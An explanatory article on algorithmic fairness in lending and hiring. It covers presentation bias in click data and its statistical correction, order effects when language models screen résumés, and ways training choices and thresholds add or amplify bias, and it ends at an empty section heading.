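# Presentation bias, algorithmic bias, and why group fairness metrics do not apply to single explanations

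## A decision, its data and its explanation

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that rank, score or select people treat them fairly. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and US courts to inform decisions about bail and parole. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and an institution applies those patterns to new ones. Researchers in the field come from computer science, philosophy and law, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, they often talk past one another because they have not made clear what they think fairness requires.

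These researchers mostly look for unfairness by comparing groups. For example, they compare how often a bank approves women and men, or how often it wrongly refuses them. An applicant whom the bank refuses gets a letter about her own case but doesn't see these comparisons.

### From past records to a letter

Suppose a bank wants software to help it decide on loan applications. Its staff start with data on old loans. Each loan has features, which are inputs such as income, property, family status and credit history, and a label, which records whether the borrower repaid. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) calls this stage measurement and warns that the word is misleading, because it suggests neutral recording when people are making a series of choices. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a borrower who paid everything back eight months late counts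 as having repaid. The book also points out that "creditworthiness" is a construct lenders made up in order to extend credit successfully, not a property people have in the way they have a height. The choice of label matters more than the choice of any one feature, because a flaw in the label always carries over into the predictions.

The records are also incomplete, because the bank knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the people it turned away would have. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, call this the selective labels problem and give the example of a university that has no grades for the applicants it rejected. If loan officers once refused nearly everyone from one neighbourhood, the bank has almost no evidence on whether people there repay.

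Next comes training. Write x for an applicant's features and y for the label, with y = 1 for a borrower who repaid and y = 0 for one who defaulted. Training is a search through some permitted set of functions for the function f that fits the old loans best. In the standard formulation that Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, set out, "best" means the smallest total squared error:

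L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The sum runs over all the past loans. If ten past borrowers have identical features and seven of them repaid, the function must give all ten the same score s. Together they contribute 7(1 − s)² + 3s² to the error, which is smallest at s = 0.7. The score is therefore the fraction of borrowers with the same features who repaid. Even when it matches that fraction exactly, it can mislead about any one of the ten, since each of them either repaid or did not.

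The bank turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold, say 0.7, and approving applications that score at or above it. Training does not determine this threshold. A bank might derive it from the profit on a good loan and the loss on a bad one, or from how much money it has to lend. In a toy hiring example, Barocas and colleagues let the cutoff depend on how many people the employer wants to hire. Thresholds can also cause harm themselves. Hellström and colleagues describe a system that rejects an application it has classified as "approve" because the probability of that classification falls below a required level. Fewer records usually mean more uncertainty, so such a rule can disadvantage groups about which the bank has little data.

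The decision then feeds back into the records. Approved applicants become part of next year's training data, while declined applicants have no outcome to record. This is one reason to picture the process as a loop, as Barocas and colleagues do.

Last, the bank may explain its decision. "Explanation" can mean several different things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of them: information about the training data, audits of the system's accuracy, the factors that mattered most in a person's case, or what that person could change to get a different result. The last two concern one case. A single explanation is an account of why a system reached one decision about one case, and it is usually the only kind an applicant receives.

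### Three meanings of "bias"

People who call such a system biased may mean any of three things, and arguments go wrong when the meaning shifts halfway through.

Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from the US standards agency, contrasts this with random error, which can distort any single result but balances out on average. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose delivery estimates are consistently a few hours too early. A lender's scores are biased in this sense if they average 0.6 among borrowers of whom 70% repay. The lender can check for this bias without knowing anyone's race or sex.

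Newspapers, and most people outside the field, use "bias" to mean unfair treatment. Hellström and colleagues cite a similar legal sense, judgement based on preconceived notions or prejudice instead of an impartial evaluation of the facts. Using the word this way requires a moral or legal standard, which the data do not provide. Barocas and colleagues mostly avoid this use because, they say, different disciplines understand it differently.

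Engineers sometimes use "bias" to mean a tendency, without implying that anything is wrong. Infinitely many functions fit a set of past loans perfectly, but most of them memorise the old cases and fail on new ones. Training therefore has to favour some functions over others, for instance by allowing only straight-line relationships. Tom Mitchell called this preference bias in a 1980 paper. It is now usually called inductive bias, and no method of learning from examples works without it. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (Lindloff and Siegert, 2025) describes an even more neutral use in neural networks, where "bias" is a constant that engineers add to a weighted sum of inputs.

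*Pseudo AI Bias* (2022) looks for a common core by comparing definitions from the social and natural sciences. It extracts three shared properties: deviation from the truth, systematic rather than random error, and a tendency to favour or oppose something. Fazelpour and Danks prefer a single neutral formula, which defines algorithmic bias as systematic deviation relative to some norm. Their version is more useful because the speaker has to name the norm. A credit model can show no deviation from its records even when those records reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes such a case, in which a model might maximise a lender's overall profit and still deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants. Conversely, *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) allows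 for biases that have no bearing on fairness, and for others that designers introduce on purpose to correct an existing one.

Lindloff and Siegert go further and argue that the opposite of fairness is discrimination, not bias. By discrimination they mean drawing distinctions along irrelevant lines. They imagine a school curriculum built from data on every child in the world. No group is missing or overrepresented, yet the single standard that results suits a disabled child or a selectively mute one badly. The example shows that complete data do not guarantee a fair result. It is weaker proof that no bias is present, because somebody chose to design one curriculum for everybody, and Hellström and colleagues call slanted choices about a system's inputs and outputs "specification bias".

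### Protected attributes, proxies and base rates

Under any norm, judging unfairness between groups requires specifying which groups matter. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which decisions should not, or may not lawfully, depend. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, lists race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability for the United States, and adds that the exact list varies by statute.

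It is disputed whether the legal protection covers only lenders treating people differently because of a protected attribute, or also disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy has discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The main US rules on credit discrimination are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" from that regulation and stated that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The effective date is July 21, 2026, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on October 29 to stop the change, according to Rouzer (2026),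 *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, an announcement for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them.

Removing the protected attribute from the data achieves little by itself, because other features, called proxies, carry the same information. The standard example is a postcode, from which a lender can infer a good deal about an applicant's likely race where housing is segregated. Hellström and colleagues add height and hairstyle. Proxies are hard to remove because many of them are also relevant to the decision. Barocas and colleagues mention the age at which someone started programming, which correlates with gender in our society and is also relevant to how well that person can do a programming job.

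Philosophers and lawyers use the word "proxy" more narrowly, and they disagree about where to draw the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four accounts. On the first, a feature is a proxy for race if it correlates strongly with race. The second requires that the feature predict repayment only because of that correlation, which excludes a postcode because it also reflects income and wealth. The third is historical and includes the postcode, because past housing discrimination is part of the reason postcode and race are correlated. On the fourth, a postcode is a proxy when a lender deliberately uses it to select for or against people of one race. For tracing how information travels through a model, it is enough to use the broad sense, in which a proxy is any feature that carries information about a protected attribute, whether or not using it is wrong.

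A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted. If 60 of 100 applicants in a group would repay, the group's base rate of repayment is 60%. Base rates often differ between groups, but the recorded difference may be inaccurate. Arrest records, for example, overstate crime in neighbourhoods that police patrol more heavily. Repayment figures may be accurate and still reflect a gap in wealth that earlier discrimination created. In either case, a model that fits the records will reproduce the difference.

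### Two hundred applicants

In an invented example, a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and group membership is a protected attribute. The lender's system scores every applicant and applies the same threshold of 0.7 to all of them.

| Group | What the applicant would do | Approved | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repay | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| A | Default | 8 | 32 | 40 |
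| B | Repay | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| B | Default | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The base rate of repayment is 60% in A and 40% in B. In both groups, the lender approves some people who will default and refuses some who would have repaid. Fairness researchers compute several rates from counts like these, and the lender may treat the two groups equally by one rate but not by another.

A real lender could not fill in the "Declined" column, because applicants who were declined had no chance to repay the loan. This is known as the selective labels problem. Real audits have to estimate the missing figures or work without them. The example assumes they are known, so any remaining difficulty does not come from missing data.

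The lender declined four people in group B who would have repaid. One of them had a score of 0.66, and her letter gives two reasons, a short credit history and high debt relative to her income. Both statements may be true. The score may also be accurate, in the sense that about two thirds of people with her features repay, and she is one of them. Or something may have gone wrong before the lender compared her score with the threshold.

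Any unfairness in the decision could have come from different sources. In *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) separate unfairness that comes from the data from unfairness that comes from the algorithm. Their catalogue includes presentation bias, which results from how information is shown, and algorithmic bias, which they define narrowly as bias that is absent from the input data and added only by the algorithm. Others use "algorithmic bias" much more broadly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, applies it to unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal outcomes and to problems at any stage of building a system. The refused applicant's case therefore raises the questions of where any bias came from and what anyone can say about its effect on her, using either her letter or the whole table.

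## Presentation bias: how the way information is shown distorts data

Presentation bias is bias that results from how information is presented. Mehrabi and colleagues take this definition from a 2018 article on bias on the Web by the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates. Users of search engines, shops and job sites can click only on items they see, so there are no clicks on the items they weren't shown, just as a bank has no repayment record for a loan it never made. A company that treats clicks as a record of what people want will conclude that nobody wants the items it didn't show.

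The first version of the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues listed presentation bias among many biases in data. A later version groups biases by where they occur in a loop between data, algorithms and users, and puts presentation bias under "Algorithm to User", next to algorithmic bias. The definition stayed the same, but the new heading fits it better because the distortion starts on a screen and then enters a dataset.

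### From the screen to the data and back

One of the running examples in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* is a site where recruiters search for job candidates. Such a site shows candidates in a ranked list, and recruiters look mostly at the top and click on some of the profiles they notice. The site's engineers train the next ranking model on the logged clicks, treating a click as a sign of a good candidate. The new model may then put a candidate at the top partly because the previous list did.

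Presentation bias enters the data when clicks are logged. A profile that a recruiter doesn't click is recorded as a zero, whether the recruiter read and rejected it or never scrolled far enough to see it. Mehrabi and colleagues describe the effect in a search engine, where the top results become more and more popular because of their placement rather than their content.

### Position, ranking, popularity and sampling bias

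Position bias, the effect of an item's place on the screen, is the most studied form of presentation bias. An item's appearance matters too. A tall result with a picture, for example, may well draw attention from halfway down the page. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) uses logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu that also record each result's height in pixels and whether it is a video, an image or an advertisement. Some authors use "presentation bias" to mean the effect of order alone.

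According to Mehrabi and colleagues, ranking bias occurs because people think the top results are the most relevant and so click on them more. Someone who notices the first and fifth results equally well may still click on the first because she trusts the search engine.

Popularity bias means that popular items get more exposure. Presentation bias can cause it, since clicks from a good position make an item look popular, but so can fake reviews and social bots. Sampling bias is a separate problem that arises when the people or cases in a dataset are a non-random selection, for instance when a survey reaches few rural households. A click log can include every user of a site and still have presentation bias, because each user saw only a small part of the site's content.

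### Correcting the clicks

Suppose a site has two equally relevant items and shows each 1,000 times, one always in the first slot and the other always in the second. Users notice the first slot 80% of the time and the second 40% of the time, and they click half of the items they notice. The first item gets 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 400 clicks and the second gets 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 200, so click counts make the first item look twice as good. Even a better item can get fewer clicks because of its position. If users clicked the second item 90% of the times they noticed it, it would still get only 360 clicks.

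The usual correction is to divide each count by the chance that users noticed the slot. Here that gives 400 / 0.8 = 500 and 200 / 0.4 = 500, the number of clicks each item would have had if everybody had noticed it. Researchers call this inverse propensity weighting, and the "propensity" is the chance that a user notices the item. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, borrowed the idea from causal inference and used it to train ranking systems on clicks. In its simplest form, the model behind it is

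P(click on item d in slot k) = pₖ × r_d

where pₖ is the chance that a user notices slot k and r_d is the chance that the user finds item d relevant. Over n displays, the expected number of clicks is n × pₖ × r_d. Dividing by pₖ leaves n × r_d, which no longer depends on the slot. In training, each click simply gets a weight of 1/pₖ, so a click in the first slot counts as 1.25 and a click in the second as 2.5. Because the weights apply to single clicks, the method also works for searches that occur only once.

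Joachims and colleagues tested this with simulated clicks, for which they knew the true relevance of every result. As they added clicks, the corrected ranker approached the performance of one trained on complete expert ratings, while the ranker trained on raw clicks hardly improved. Adding clicks from the same layout reduces random error but not the systematic error that the layout causes.

### What the correction assumes

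The correction works only if users have some chance of noticing every relevant item. An item that the site never displays has zero clicks and a propensity of zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. The correction therefore can't repair the case in the definition, where users do not see the content at all. The only remedy is to show such items to some users, for example by mixing a few into ordinary lists, and to accept that some will be poor.

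The site also needs to know the propensities. Joachims and colleagues measure them with a small experiment in which the search engine sometimes swaps the top result with a lower one. They compare how often users click on the same result in each position. In the example above, moving the first item to the second slot would cut its clicks from 400 to 200, so users notice the second slot half as often as the first. This ratio is enough, because multiplying all the propensities by the same number doesn't change which item comes out ahead.

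Underestimating how often users notice an item is worse than overestimating it. If the site assumed that users notice the second slot 50% of the time, it would credit the second item with 400 clicks, which is too few but better than the uncorrected 200. If it assumed 10%, it would credit the item with 2,000. In the simulations, too, overestimating small propensities was tolerable, while underestimating them could do harm.

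Engineers therefore often set a minimum propensity, a practice called clipping. With a minimum of 0.1, no click can count more than ten times. Clipping makes the results less erratic, especially when clicks are few, but it leaves part of the bias in place. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, finds it surprising that researchers put so much emphasis on proving their estimators unbiased and then use clipped, biased versions in their experiments.

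The simple model makes a further assumption, which is that relevance alone decides whether a user who notices an item clicks on it. Trust in the ranking breaks this assumption. Oosterhuis describes an extended model for such cases:

P(click on item d in slot k) = αₖ × r_d + βₖ

Here βₖ stands for clicks that a slot attracts regardless of relevance. Suppose that 100 users click on the first item only because the site put it first, bringing its total to 500 clicks. Dividing by 0.8 gives 625, so the item ranks above an equally good one whose corrected count is 500. Subtracting the 100 clicks before dividing fixes this, provided the site knows how many to subtract. Oosterhuis also proves that corrections of this family can be unbiased only if the chance of a click is a straight-line function of relevance, as it is in both formulas. If the relationship is different, for instance because users'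 trust and judgement interact in a more complicated way, no correction of this kind can guarantee the right answer.

### Results on real search logs

Joachims and colleagues also tested the correction on a live search engine for scientific articles. They trained two rankers, one with the correction and one without, on about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days. They estimated the propensities from another seven days in which they swapped the positions of results. They then mixed the two rankers' results into one list and counted which ranker's results got more clicks for each query. The corrected ranker won 95 of these comparisons, lost 60 and tied 102.

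Results were less encouraging in a much larger test using Baidu's logs, which cover more than 1.2 billion search sessions and come with expert relevance ratings for 397,572 query-document pairs. In the first experiments on this data, four correction methods did no better overall than training on raw clicks. But those experiments were flawed. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) points out that putting the documents in random order would have beaten every model in the original comparison, and that one of the methods used position-bias values from a software library instead of estimates for Baidu.

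Hager and colleagues repeated the work more carefully. They first checked for position bias, and all four estimation methods showed that Baidu's users strongly favour the top of the page. They then trained six language models from scratch on the clicks and compared each model's ranking with the expert ratings using DCG@10, which adds up the relevance of the top ten results and gives more weight to higher positions.

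| How the model learns | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weighting | Another correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one result at a time | 7.251 | 6.296 | 7.456 (two-tower) |
| From whole lists | 8.478 | 7.450 | 7.802 (dual learning) |

The two-tower model, which has one part for the attention each slot gets and another for relevance, did slightly better than its raw-click counterpart. Every other correction made the ranking worse. Inverse propensity weighting on single results scored lower than a random order, which scored about 6.69. The corrections made little difference in smaller models trained on features computed in advance. The choice between learning from single results and learning from whole lists mattered far more than click correction.

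Yet the corrections did improve those smaller models' click predictions. Hager and colleagues consider several reasons why this did not lead to better rankings. Experts and users may disagree about what is relevant. BM25, an old formula that scores documents by how well their words match the query, came closer to the experts' ratings than any model trained on clicks. Another possible reason is that the models were trained on results in the top ten, while the experts rated documents drawn from the top thousand, many of which were probably much less relevant.

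Baidu's search engine already ranked results well, which can undermine the correction for position. A good engine puts relevant items at the top, so the more relevant items also get more attention. Suppose users notice the first slot 80% of the time and the second 40%, and choose 60% of the first-slot items they notice and 30% of the second-slot items. Per 1,000 displays, the slots get 480 and 120 clicks. An engineer who attributes the whole difference to position will conclude that users notice the second slot a quarter as often as the first, or 20% of the time. After the correction, both items have 600 clicks and look equally good, although the first is twice as good.

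According to *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025), researchers typically test corrections on logs from weak rankers, where they can assume that position and relevance are unrelated. Real systems often have strong rankers, which makes that assumption unsafe. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) analyses this problem for two-tower models and proposes reweighting the data to reduce it when the model of user behaviour is wrong. Swapping results at random avoids the problem because it compares the same item in two positions. Hager and colleagues had only Baidu's existing logs, so they relied on documents that happened to appear in different positions. They warn that these differences in position probably had causes that the logs do not show.

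The two sets of results are compatible because Joachims and colleagues measured which ranking users clicked on, while Hager and colleagues measured which ranking experts preferred. There is good reason to correct clicks when a site's operators can run their own exchange experiment and care about their own users' choices. The Baidu results are a reason not to treat corrected clicks as a record of true relevance, or of merit when the items are job candidates.

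### When the reader is a language model

The surveys use "presentation bias" in the sense described so far, in which a display influences users and their behaviour becomes data. In a wider sense, the term also covers distortion from the order, format or wording in which information reaches the system itself. This sense matters more now that employers give applications to language models. Even when a model receives the full text of two résumés and no user clicks are involved, its answer may depend on which résumé came first. Whether that effect belongs to the data or to the model is a separate question.

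The basic experiment is to give a model the same material in different orders and compare its answers. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes one from January 2025, based on a 1946 study by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Two candidates had the same good and bad qualities, but one description listed the good ones first and the other listed the bad ones first. In 65.5% of trials, ChatGPT picked the candidate whose good qualities came first, and in 31% it picked the other. Gemini picked each candidate in 47.5% of trials. Claude always refused to choose, saying the candidates were identical.

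Newer experiments use whole résumés. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 of them for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing particular qualifications so that they knew which résumé in a pair was stronger. They showed each pair to four language models in both orders. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% more often for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger résumé came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, but this doesn't quite follow, because the models could also declare a tie. The team also tested lists of four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was the most likely choice overall, but its chances fell as it moved from last place towards the top.

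Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found the opposite preference. They ran 41,717 paired comparisons on nine open-weight models, again in both orders. The résumés in each pair were identical except that one had an extra section on community activities and interests, which usually hinted at the person's ethnic background. When the instructions ruled out ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine called at least 94% of the pairs a tie.

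The forced choices also produced what looked like serious discrimination. In comparisons with Anglo candidates, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, but the disparity disappeared once the models could answer "tie". An auditor who used only the forced-choice version would have reported a bias that came from the form of the question. But allowing ties doesn't remove all presentation bias. The models in the study by Roy and colleagues had that option and still reacted to the order of the two résumés, even though one was better.

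Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, compared the effect of list order with the effects of race and gender. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, credit files and emergency patients to five current models, changing the names to suggest different groups. When a model ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 positions on average (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.18), or about one place in every nine lists. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same rankings. The difference between the two is within the margin of error, so order mattered at least about as much as group membership, but the study can't establish that it mattered more.

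Some changes in presentation did not affect the differences between groups. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions in two ways, the gap between the ratings of Black and white applicants did not change. It had seemed to reverse at first, but only because the two groups had different applications in that part of the test. Having the models answer through a software function instead of in text did not create a gap either. These checks only compared groups, so a new wording could still raise or lower everyone's score.

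Some models favour the first candidate and others the last, so an employer can't apply a correction worked out for one model to another. There is also no equivalent of the noticing probability to divide by. Instead, the employer can run each comparison in every order and average the results. That takes two runs for a pair and 24 for a list of four, but more than 3.6 million for a list of ten, so longer lists require a random sample of orders. Scoring résumés one at a time removes the effect of candidate order, but the order of information inside each résumé may still have an effect, as it did for ChatGPT in the test with good and bad qualities.

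## Algorithmic bias: what the algorithm adds

Mehrabi and colleagues use a narrow definition of algorithmic bias, which counts only the bias that the algorithm adds to its input data. A hiring program trained on past managers' decisions has no algorithmic bias if it rejects women as often as the managers did, because it has only copied their decisions. If it rejects women more often, the difference is algorithmic bias.

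*Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring tools, quotes a wide definition, under which algorithmic bias exists whenever a system's outputs benefit or disadvantage some people more than others without a justified reason. This definition covers inequality from any source, and the article counts biased training data as one. It is the natural definition for a rejected applicant, who loses the job whatever the source, but an engineer needs a narrower one, limited to bias the algorithm adds, because she has to know whether to change the records or the program. *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, by Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, calls bias in the data "pre-existing bias" and bias from the system's design "technical bias".

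### What the system optimises

Every learning system maximises or minimises a quantity that its designers choose. That choice can disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it and the system never learned a prejudice. The best-known example involves a job advertisement.

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2018) describes a Facebook advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) that ran in 191 countries. Lambrecht and Tucker told Facebook to show it to men and women aged 18 and over. Each time a user loads a page, Facebook holds an automatic auction among advertisers, based partly on their bids and how likely the user is to click. The advertisement reached over 20% more men than women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received about 412,000 views and women about 284,000.

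Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167% of the time compared with 0.131%, so the algorithm probably had not learned that women were less interested. Women did not spend less time on Facebook either. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the algorithm had picked up local prejudice, and found that the gap was not reliably larger or smaller in countries where women had more schooling, more paid work or stronger legal equality. This check is weaker than the others because many countries had no figures. The equality index, for example, covered only 42 countries.

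The remaining explanation was price. Job advertisers compete with all other advertisers for the same users, and women cost more to reach, probably because they make many of the decisions about household shopping. An algorithm that chooses the cheapest views will therefore show a job advertisement to more men than women. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that the price difference on Facebook was a tiny fraction of a cent. However, a bid that is only slightly too low still loses the auction. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) reports that when Tucker repeated the test on Google, the price was 19 cents for men and 20 cents for women. Men received about 38,000 views, compared with about 29,000 for women.

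Price can't explain every such gap. In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) advertised STEM to high-school students on social media. On average, the ads got 24 fewer views from girls than from boys, although the ads cost the same for both.

It is also debatable whether the Facebook result meets the narrow definition. The advertiser's instructions were neutral and the clicks favoured women, so neither contained the bias. But other companies' bids are also inputs to the auction, and those differed by sex. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that publishing the code would not have helped a regulator, who would have found only a program for keeping advertising costs down. They also tried the obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform rejected the advertisement because US federal law does not allow employers to aim job advertisements at one sex.

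### One model for groups that differ

A model can also treat a group badly because it averages over people for whom the same feature means different things. Mehrabi and colleagues call this aggregation bias. Their example is HbA1c, a blood measurement that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels differ in complicated ways between sexes and ethnic groups, so a single model is unlikely to suit every group, even if the training data represent them equally.

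The same can happen in lending. Suppose that among applicants with short credit histories, 50% of those in group A repay and 80% of those in group B do, because many people in B recently arrived from abroad and haven't had time to build a history. If the records contain equal numbers from each group and the model can't distinguish the groups, it gives all these applicants a score of 0.65. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender refuses them all, including those from B, who would have scored 0.8 based on their own group's repayment rate. If 90% of the records come from A, the score falls to 0.53.

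Every record in this example is correct, and collecting more of them would not change the result. To change it, the lender would have to give the model a feature that separates the two kinds of short history. Group membership would separate them, but it is a protected attribute and the law may forbid its use.

### Regularisation, compression and training time

Engineers usually penalise complicated models to stop them from memorising their data, a practice called regularisation. One common method, weight decay, adds a penalty that grows with the square of each weight in the model. Suppose a certain feature raises the chance of repayment by d, and n people in the records have it. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the feature's weight w, training minimises

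n(d − w)² + λw²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at w = nd / (n + λ). With d = 0.3 and λ = 100, a feature that 10,000 people have gets a weight of 0.297, which is almost the full effect. A feature that only 100 people have gets 0.15, or half of it. The penalty is the same for both, but it mostly removes the pattern that matters to the smaller group.

Too little regularisation can also add bias. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, trained image classifiers on data whose bias they controlled. They randomly assigned each type of object to a positive or a negative class, then inverted more of the images in the negative class. Inversion was unrelated to what an image showed, but a model could use it to guess the class. When the data were only partly biased, the models relied on this clue more than the data justified.

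The effect was smallest for models of intermediate complexity. Hall and colleagues suggest that very simple models depend on whatever is easiest to recognise, which here was the inversion. Very complex models, they suggest, can learn both the object and the inversion, and use the inversion to become more confident. The weight decay that added the least bias was almost three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy, so an engineer who tunes only for accuracy may get more bias than necessary.

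Compression makes a trained model smaller, for instance by deleting most of its weights, so that it can run on a phone. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Sara Hooker and colleagues, 2020) found that compression can sharply increase errors for groups that are rare in the data while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged, so a company that checks only overall accuracy will miss the increase.

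The length of training matters for a similar reason. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that when one group is much larger than another, training can produce a model that has learned little beyond the majority's patterns. It also calculates a minimum amount of further training needed to get past this stage. In the experiments by Hall and colleagues, models added a lot of bias early in training when the group was easier to recognise than the class, but early training reduced the bias when the class was easier to recognise.

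### From a score to a yes or no

Bias can enter even when every score is accurate. Take 100 applicants with identical features, 60 of whom will repay. If a lender approves a share q of them at random, the expected number of mistakes is

40q + 60(1 − q) = 60 − 20q

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 loan applicants, 60 of whom would repay. Approving 60 of them at random leads to 48 mistakes on average, while approving all of them leads to 40. The rule with the fewest errors therefore predicts repayment for everyone, and a 60% repayment rate in the data becomes a 100% approval rate in the decisions. Researchers call this increase bias amplification.

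Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B will repay, and that the lender knows nothing else about the applicants. An accurate model gives everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves everyone in A and nobody in B, so a 20-point difference in repayment rates becomes a 100-point difference in approval rates. With the same model and data but a threshold of 0.7, the lender refuses everyone and the difference in approval rates disappears.

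Real lenders know more than this, but the effect remains when their information is poor. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) analyze two classes whose features follow bell curves. If 75% of cases belong to the first class and the curves are half a standard deviation apart, then by their formula the most accurate rule predicts the first class about 99% of the time. They call this amplification unavoidable because any change to the rule would cause more errors, but that applies only if somebody needs a yes or no and wants as few errors as possible. A lender that uses the scores directly, for example to set interest rates, doesn't amplify anything at this step.

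Leino and colleagues also found avoidable amplification. When they trained models on small datasets split evenly between two classes, the models still favoured one class if more of the weak clues pointed towards it. The cause was gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps and gives weak clues too much influence until it has processed enough data. In a model that labelled faces as "attractive" or not, removing such clues eliminated 95% of the bias in its predictions. Their method did not make the models less accurate.

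### Amplification in trained models

*Men Also Like Shopping* by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) drew attention to bias amplification. They trained a model to label the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training photographs but only 16% in the model's predictions. For serving, the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. The tilt towards one sex grew by an average of 5 percentage points across all activities.

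Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction, which adjusts the predictions until the share of men in each activity is close to the share in the training data. It raised the share of male cooks from 16% to 20% and reduced average amplification by 40.5%. The correction has to process all the photographs together, because a single photograph has no gender ratio.

Later researchers confirmed that amplification exists but found problems with how Zhao and colleagues had measured it. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined a second model from the same study, which recognised objects and the sex of the people next to them. The original measure treated ovens as a male object because most oven photographs contained men. But the dataset had about 2.5 times as many men as women, and ovens appeared with women more often than that ratio would predict. The original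 study had also reported that the model associated keyboards with men too strongly. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted men too often in photographs of keyboards but missed keyboards in photographs of men.

Most of the amplification in this second model came from where its threshold was set. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. Once Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold so that the shares matched, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction by Zhao and colleagues had reduced it only to 0.021.

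Wang and Russakovsky's own measure compares how often a group receives a prediction with how often it has the actual outcome. The lender in the opening section's table has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants would repay and the lender approves 62. In group B, 40 would repay and it approves 48. The gap between the groups is 20 points in repayment but 14 in approvals, so the lender reduces the disparity instead of amplifying it. A model that matched its labels perfectly would show no amplification, even if prejudiced loan officers had produced the labels. As Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge, the measure treats the patterns in the data as correct, which makes it less suitable for judging whether loans or jobs go to the right people.

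Settings chosen after training can also affect an image generator's bias. Image generators turn random noise into a picture over a number of steps. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers and changed only the settings. As they increased the number of steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. They did not know the share in the training data, so this result alone doesn't show amplification. In a simpler test, they trained a model on handwritten digits, most of which had the background colour paired with that digit. The model produced these pairings less often than they appeared in the training data when it used few steps, and more often when it used many.

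Some apparent amplification comes from a poor comparison. Roos and colleagues describe a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with its training images and at first found that the program exaggerated gender stereotypes. Much of the difference, but not all, disappeared when they accounted for a mismatch in the text: the training captions were detailed, while the test prompts were short and did not mention gender.

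### Is bias only a data problem?

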